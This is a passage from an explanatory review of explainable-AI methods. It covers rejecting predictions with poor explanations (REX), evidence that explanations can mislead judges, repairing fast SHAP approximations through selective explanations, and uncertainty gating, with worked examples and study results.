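None of these items is a list of word scores. A platform could probably comply by quoting the offending passage and citing its rule on hate speech. Faithfulness matters for the facts the platform relied on. If a classifier flagged a post for naming a religious group but the statement cites an insult elsewhere in the post, the user would contest the wrong point. Users do contest these decisions, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them in the Act's first two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge 50*. This figure doesn't show how many had an inaccurate explanation.

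### Whether explanations mislead their readers

Stradiotti and colleagues also argue that poor explanations persuade people to accept wrong predictions. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether well-written explanations help readers. Their model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned its SHAP scores into short texts. The same two language models stood in for human readers and made 2,730 judgements in five experiments. One task was to estimate a forecast's error, and another was to predict how the forecast would change if its inputs changed. The texts did not significantly improve the accuracy of their judgements in any experiment.

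In the last experiment, the researchers altered the recent consumption figures so that winter weeks looked too low and summer weeks too high. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable.

| Input | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (forecast reliable) | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Altered (forecast unreliable) | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The text made the judges more likely to call any prediction reliable. This helped slightly on ordinary inputs but halved the share of unreliable predictions they caught.

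Lukassen and colleagues also report that the texts raised the judges' confidence slightly. In one experiment, confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale with the right text, and to 3.90 with a text written for a different week. In another, most of the increase came from adding the SHAP scores and accuracy figures, and the text made no significant further difference.

This experiment supports REX less than it first appears to. The judges were language models, and the data were energy forecasts. More importantly, the texts were misleading because the inputs had been altered, but they accurately described the SHAP scores for those inputs, so a rejector that tests faithfulness could have accepted them. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, and epistemic uncertainty could be used to trigger it.

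In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, cited by Lukassen and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of people and AI. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a similar experiment, in which recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions. Adding a written explanation made the evaluators follow the advice more often, even when it was wrong, and did not improve their decisions. However, Warren and colleagues found no significant increase of this kind in their fact-checking study.

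These results are mainly a reason not to show the explanation. If a recommendation is more useful without one, a system could deliver the label alone. REX discards the label too, which requires a further reason, such as a legal duty to explain or evidence that the label itself is unsound.

### The cost of discarding correct predictions

Stradiotti and colleagues acknowledge that REX is not designed to improve accuracy. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 predictions in the earlier example are correct. If errors are equally common among predictions with good and poor explanations, about 90 of the 100 withheld predictions will be correct. Withholding them will remove 60 poor explanations, but accuracy among the remaining predictions will still be 90 per cent.

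The balance improves if poorly explained predictions are wrong more often than others, but the improvement may be small. Suppose 20 per cent of the poorly explained predictions are wrong, compared with 7.5 per cent of the others, which again makes 100 errors in total. REX would then withhold 15 errors and 85 correct predictions, and accuracy would rise only from 90 per cent for all predictions to 90.6 per cent for the remaining 900.

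Stradiotti and colleagues suggest combining REX with a rejector that withholds predictions likely to be wrong. This would address both poor explanations and errors but lower coverage further. If each rejector independently withheld 10 per cent of predictions, coverage would fall to 81 per cent.

Someone also has to decide the withheld cases, which is hardest for large platforms. The European Commission's database recorded about 3.8 billion statements of reasons in six months of 2026. If platforms withheld 1 per cent of these decisions, people would have to review about 211,000 cases a day. Until they did, harmful posts would stay visible or harmless ones hidden, depending on the platform's default.

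Withholding poorly explained predictions is easier to justify for a lender than for a company that sorts film reviews. The lender handles far fewer cases and cannot lawfully refuse credit without an accurate reason. The review company has no such duty, so if its labels are accurate, it can leave out a doubtful explanation and still deliver every label.

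## How doubtful explanations can be repaired or postponed

A system that delivers every label can recompute doubtful explanations with a more accurate method, or postpone them until someone needs them. Either way, it needs a warning sign that is quick to compute, because testing every explanation directly would take more computing time than the system saves.

### Repairing a fast imitation of SHAP

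Accurate SHAP scores for text take a lot of computation. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) computed reference scores with KernelSHAP, which needed 8,192 runs of the classifier per text. This took 20 hours for 4,000 Yelp reviews, or about 18 seconds each.

A fast explainer, a small model trained to predict the scores, requires less computation. The one in this study computes each token's score from its embedding with a linear formula, so it needs only one run of the classifier. It is trained on sampled Shapley values, which average a token's contribution over 12 random orderings instead of all possible orderings. Sampling takes $12d + 1$ runs of the classifier for a text of $d$ tokens.

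The fast explainer sometimes fails. In a pizza review that the classifier labelled negative, it missed the phrase "not amazing", which the reference scores highlighted. Selective Explanations therefore keeps the fast explanation $A(x)$ when its estimated uncertainty $u(x)$ is low, and otherwise mixes it with a sampled explanation $M(x)$:

$$E(x) = \begin{cases} A(x) & \text{if } u(x) \le t_\alpha,\\ \lambda(x)\,A(x) + (1-\lambda(x))\,M(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

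Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested two ways to estimate the uncertainty. For deep uncertainty, they trained the fast explainer 20 times with different random seeds and averaged the variance of the scores over all tokens. For learned uncertainty, they trained a small network to predict the mean squared difference between the fast explanation and a sampled one. Learned uncertainty takes less compute because it needs one extra model instead of 20 fast explainers.

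The developer chooses the coverage $\alpha$, the share of texts that keep the fast explanation. The threshold is the matching quantile of the uncertainty scores in a separate calibration set:

$$t_\alpha = \min\{\,t : \Pr\nolimits_{\text{cal}}[u(x) \le t] \ge \alpha\,\}.$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ is the same for all texts with similar uncertainty. To set it, the developer computes a second sampled explanation $M'$ for each calibration text and finds the mix that comes closest to it on average. The solution, summed over the texts in one group, is

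$$\lambda = \frac{\sum \langle M - M',\, M - A\rangle}{\sum \lVert A - M\rVert^2}.$$

One noisy explanation can correct another because the noise in $M'$ largely cancels out. If the sampling errors are independent and average zero, $\lambda$ approaches $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + b^2)$ as the number of texts grows, where $b^2$ is the average squared error of the fast explanations and $\sigma^2$ is that of the sampled ones. The average squared error of the mix is then $b^2\sigma^2/(b^2 + \sigma^2)$, which is lower than that of either explanation alone.

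### Five texts at 80 per cent coverage

Suppose five reviews have these invented uncertainty scores:

| Review | Uncertainty | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | fast |
| 2 | 0.02 | fast |
| 3 | 0.03 | fast |
| 4 | 0.04 | fast |
| 5 | 0.12 | mixed |

At 80 per cent coverage, the threshold is 0.04, the lowest value that at least four of the five scores do not exceed. (In practice the threshold comes from earlier texts, so coverage on new ones may differ slightly from 80 per cent.)

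Suppose the fast explanations in review 5's group have an average squared error of 0.09 and the sampled ones 0.03. Then $\lambda = 0.03/0.12 = 0.25$, and the expected error of the mix is 0.0225. If the fast explainer scores the word "bland" at 0.10 and sampling gives 0.46, the mixed score is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.46 = 0.37.

If each review has 100 tokens, a sampled explanation takes 1,201 runs. Reviews 1 to 4 need one run each and review 5 needs 1,202, an average of about 241 runs per review. A developer can also start from an average budget of $N$ runs per text. If a sampled explanation takes $n$ runs, coverage must be at least $(n + 1 - N)/n$. With a budget of 500 runs per text, coverage could be as low as 58.5 per cent.

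### Results for reviews and toxic text

The 2024 experiments used a BERT classifier for the sentiment of Yelp reviews and a RoBERTa classifier for ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements labelled as toxic or harmless. They also used two tabular datasets. The table shows the rank correlation between each uncertainty score and the fast explainer's actual error, where 1 means that both rank the inputs in the same order.

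| Dataset | Deep uncertainty | Learned uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| ToxiGen | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Income (tabular) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| News popularity (tabular) | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Learned uncertainty worked best on the text datasets, where it identified poor explanations almost as well as ranking them by their true errors. Keeping only the half of the texts with the lowest uncertainty reduced the average squared error from 0.11 to 0.07 on Yelp and from 0.032 to 0.007 on ToxiGen.

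Repairing doubtful explanations also helped. When 20 per cent of the Yelp reviews received a mix of the fast and sampled explanations, the error of the worst 5 per cent fell by about 30 per cent. On ToxiGen, the sampled explanations had larger errors than the fast ones, so replacing doubtful explanations with sampled ones increased the average error. Mixing the two still reduced it.

On Yelp, repair raised the explanations' rank correlation with the reference SHAP scores from 0.2 to just over 0.3, so the order of the words still differed considerably from SHAP's. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also note that squared error and rank correlation can lead to different conclusions. If a fast explainer gave every word twice its reference score, its squared error could be large even though it ranked the words correctly.

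The classifiers were small compared with current language models, and the study left out text-generating models because no fast explainers existed for them.

### Why closeness to SHAP is not faithfulness

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call an explanation "higher-quality" if it is close to the reference SHAP scores. They justify this by citing earlier studies that found SHAP and LIME useful. But an explanation that matched SHAP exactly would still have SHAP's weaknesses, including its dependence on how the classifier reacts to texts with missing words.

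The reference scores are also estimates. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) measured the error of sampled SHAP scores on four text collections, using a type of model whose Shapley values can be computed almost exactly. The largest error in each text was typically 10 to 43 per cent of that text's largest score for KernelSHAP, and 16 to 84 per cent for another sampling method, depending on the collection. The comparison excluded IMDB because its long reviews would have needed far more than 1,000 samples each. So even 8,192 runs may not give exact values for a long Yelp review.

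Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran one test that doesn't use SHAP as the standard. They removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured classifier accuracy, which fell faster with selective explanations than with fast ones. The gap grew as more texts received a mixed explanation. This is some evidence that selective explanations are more faithful, although how the classifiers handle damaged text may have affected the result.

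Repairing the explanation also does nothing for a label that rests on a shortcut such as "!!!".

### Postponing explanations when the classifier is uncertain

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) takes its warning sign from the classifier instead of the explainer. The sign is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the model has seen too little relevant data, and it is computed before any explanation exists. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data and remains however many examples the model has seen. "Exactly what I expected" is ambiguous to any sentiment classifier, whereas a review in an unfamiliar dialect mainly creates epistemic uncertainty.

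To estimate it, the researchers compare several versions of the same classifier and take the variance of the probabilities they give to a class:

$$U(x) = \mathrm{Var}_m\bigl[f_m(x)\bigr].$$

A neural network provides separate predictions by running 50 times with different units randomly switched off. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, needs no extra runs because each tree already makes its own prediction.

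An earlier paper, *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), proposes discarding the explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high. When epistemic uncertainty is low, aleatoric uncertainty determines the type of explanation. The user gets an attribution if the classes are well separated and a counterfactual if they overlap. The counterfactual is the most similar training example with a different label. Where classes overlap, such an example is likely to be close to the input, and attributions tend to be less stable. Zhu and colleagues found both patterns in their experiments.

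Mikriukov and colleagues suggest two responses to high epistemic uncertainty. A system that must explain every prediction can use a more thorough method for the uncertain ones, and a system with a limited budget can postpone their explanations. The cost of postponement, as a share of the cost of explaining everything, is

$$q = \frac{m}{d} + (1 - \nu),$$

where $m$ is the number of runs needed to estimate uncertainty, $d$ the number needed for an explanation, and $\nu$ the share of explanations postponed. With 50 runs for uncertainty, 5,000 for a LIME explanation and 20 per cent postponed, $q$ is 0.01 + 0.80 = 0.81. For 1,000 inputs, this means 4.05 million runs instead of 5 million.

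The reduction in computation lasts only if nobody asks for most of the postponed explanations. If the system eventually computes all of them, the total computation is 1.01 times the original amount.

### Results on tables and images

The main experiments used tabular data, such as the chemical properties of wines and the shapes of beans and rice grains. The researchers added random noise to the inputs and checked whether the explanation kept its ranking of features. They counted an explanation as stable if its Kendall correlation with the original was at least 0.7, so about 85 per cent or more of feature pairs kept their order.

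The table compares all inputs with the half that had the lowest epistemic uncertainty. The shares for all inputs, in the second column, follow from the precision and recall that the study reports. These shares and the SHAP correlations are for a random forest, and the LIME correlations are for a neural network.

| Dataset | Stable, all inputs | Stable, least uncertain half | SHAP correlation: all, half | LIME correlation: all, half |
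|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 0.740, 0.777 | 0.747, 0.725 |
| Beans | 81% | 99.6% | 0.821, 0.937 | 0.635, 0.692 |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 0.879, 0.965 | 0.751, 0.811 |

Postponing half of the explanations removed nearly all the unstable ones on the beans and rice datasets. It helped much less on wine, where the remaining LIME explanations were slightly less stable than before. Mikriukov and colleagues note that epistemic uncertainty varied less between wines, so it couldn't separate them well. They recommend choosing the threshold for each dataset.

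These figures combine ten levels of noise, so the uncertainty score may partly reflect how much noise each input had. A separate comparison at fixed noise levels avoids this problem. The researchers divided the unaltered inputs into three groups by uncertainty and then added equal noise to all. The explanations in the most uncertain group were clearly the least stable on all three datasets.

The image test is much weaker evidence. On 100 photographs of tomato leaves, average uncertainty and average stability had a correlation of −1.0, but across only seven noise levels. Each increase in noise raised uncertainty and lowered stability, so any other quantity that rose with each increase would also have had a correlation of −1.0 with stability.

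Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that low uncertainty goes with greater faithfulness. They replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and measured how far the prediction moved. It moved further for inputs with low uncertainty. However, they measured the change in log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1. These invented predictions show the effect:

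| | Probability before and after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident prediction | 0.999, 0.980 | 0.019 | 3.0 |
| Doubtful prediction | 0.60, 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

The confident prediction's explanation looks five times as good as the less confident prediction's in log-odds, but only about an eighth as good in probability. The researchers chose log-odds because probabilities near 1 hardly move even when important evidence is removed. That concern is reasonable, but without a comparison that replaces random features in each group, the larger change may come from the kind of prediction rather than from better explanations.

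Another test added columns of pure noise to the data and retrained the models. For uncertain inputs, SHAP gave more of its total score to the noise. This could also be faithful, since a model may really depend on noise where it has seen few useful examples.

None of these experiments tests the other proposed response, which is to use a more thorough method for uncertain inputs. Taking more samples would reduce the random error in a LIME explanation, but it would not help if the explanation changes because the classifier treats very similar inputs differently.

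### Why REX's results seem to disagree

For Mikriukov and colleagues, uncertainty is a useful warning sign, but in the tests of REX, low confidence was a poor guide to bad explanations. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Uncertainty gating | Tests of REX |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | versions of the classifier disagree | the two class probabilities are close |
| Stable explanation | changes little when noise alters the input | changes little when the method runs again on the same input |
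| Faithfulness measured by | change in log-odds | change in probability |
| Plausibility | not considered | required for a good explanation |
| Data | tables and images | tables |

The kind of uncertainty measured can greatly change which inputs are flagged. Suppose five versions of a classifier all give one input a probability of 0.55. Their average confidence is low, but their variance is zero. For another input, four versions give 1.00 and one gives 0.50. The average is 0.90, but the variance is 0.04. A confidence check would flag the first input, while an epistemic check based on variance would flag the second.

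This can't be the whole explanation. Stradiotti and colleagues tested a rejector for unfamiliar inputs, which is close to the idea of epistemic uncertainty, but it did little better than confidence on most datasets.

The labels probably matter more. In the main tests of REX, only 10 per cent of explanations counted as unfaithful and 10 per cent as unstable, but 60 per cent of explanations on the sleep data were poor, so at least two-thirds of the poor ones failed only on plausibility. Epistemic uncertainty indicates sparse training data, and there is no obvious reason for it to predict whether an explanation highlights the features an expert expects.

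Stradiotti and colleagues repeated the tests with different shares of explanations marked as unfaithful and unstable. When they raised each share from 5 to 20 per cent, the AUROC of the confidence rejector changed as follows:

| Dataset | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Facial attributes | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Reoffending | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Sleep | 0.28 | 0.22 |

On the first three datasets, confidence became more informative as faithfulness and stability received more weight. Judging plausibility with a language model instead of a fixed list of relevant features raised the AUROC of the rejector for unfamiliar inputs from 0.54 to 0.79 on the sleep data, with the same classifier and explanation method.

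The sleep result remains unexplained. More confident predictions had worse explanations there, and the pattern became stronger as faithfulness and stability were given more weight. The use of probabilities may contribute, because explanations of confident predictions can appear unfaithful on that scale. But in the main test at most 10 per cent of the explanations were poor for that reason, too few to account for most of the effect. The classifier also learned from only 100 examples. Mikriukov and colleagues found weaker correlations on their smallest dataset, which had 235 training examples, but that does not explain why the correlation reversed here.

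Researchers could settle much of this by computing confidence and epistemic uncertainty for the same predictions, then testing each against separate labels for faithfulness, stability and plausibility.

### What is known about text

Neither study of epistemic uncertainty used text, and Selective Explanations measured the uncertainty of the explainer, not the classifier. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) comes closer. It measures whether the answers of language models that reason in steps depend on the steps that should support them. Less faithful answers tended to have higher entropy, meaning the model was less sure of them. Entropy had a correlation of between 0.48 and 0.88 with the part of the measure that records dependence on steps that should not matter.

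The link between uncertainty and unfaithfulness became much weaker, and sometimes reversed, for reasoning steps further from the answer. Entropy combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so the result doesn't show which is the better warning sign. Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak relationship between entropy and the sufficiency of written explanations. An uncertainty threshold that works for one kind of explanation may therefore fail for another.

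Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, studied the stability of explanations for text models but did not use uncertainty as a warning sign. They computed leave-one-out attributions, then swapped, deleted or shuffled parts of the text, or translated it into another language and back, and recorded how often the top-scoring word changed. It changed 73 per cent less often for large generative models than for encoder classifiers, the family that includes BERT. Among the generative models, stability improved by 44 per cent between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but larger models cost more to run.

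A developer could therefore pay for a larger model instead of a more thorough explanation method. The larger model may label the text for different reasons, so switching to it would not repair the explanation of the original model's output.

Uncertainty gating would be easy to try on a BERT classifier, which also has units that a developer can switch off at random. The results would be harder to judge than those for the bean or wine data, because a small edit can reverse the meaning of a text, and the explanation should change too.
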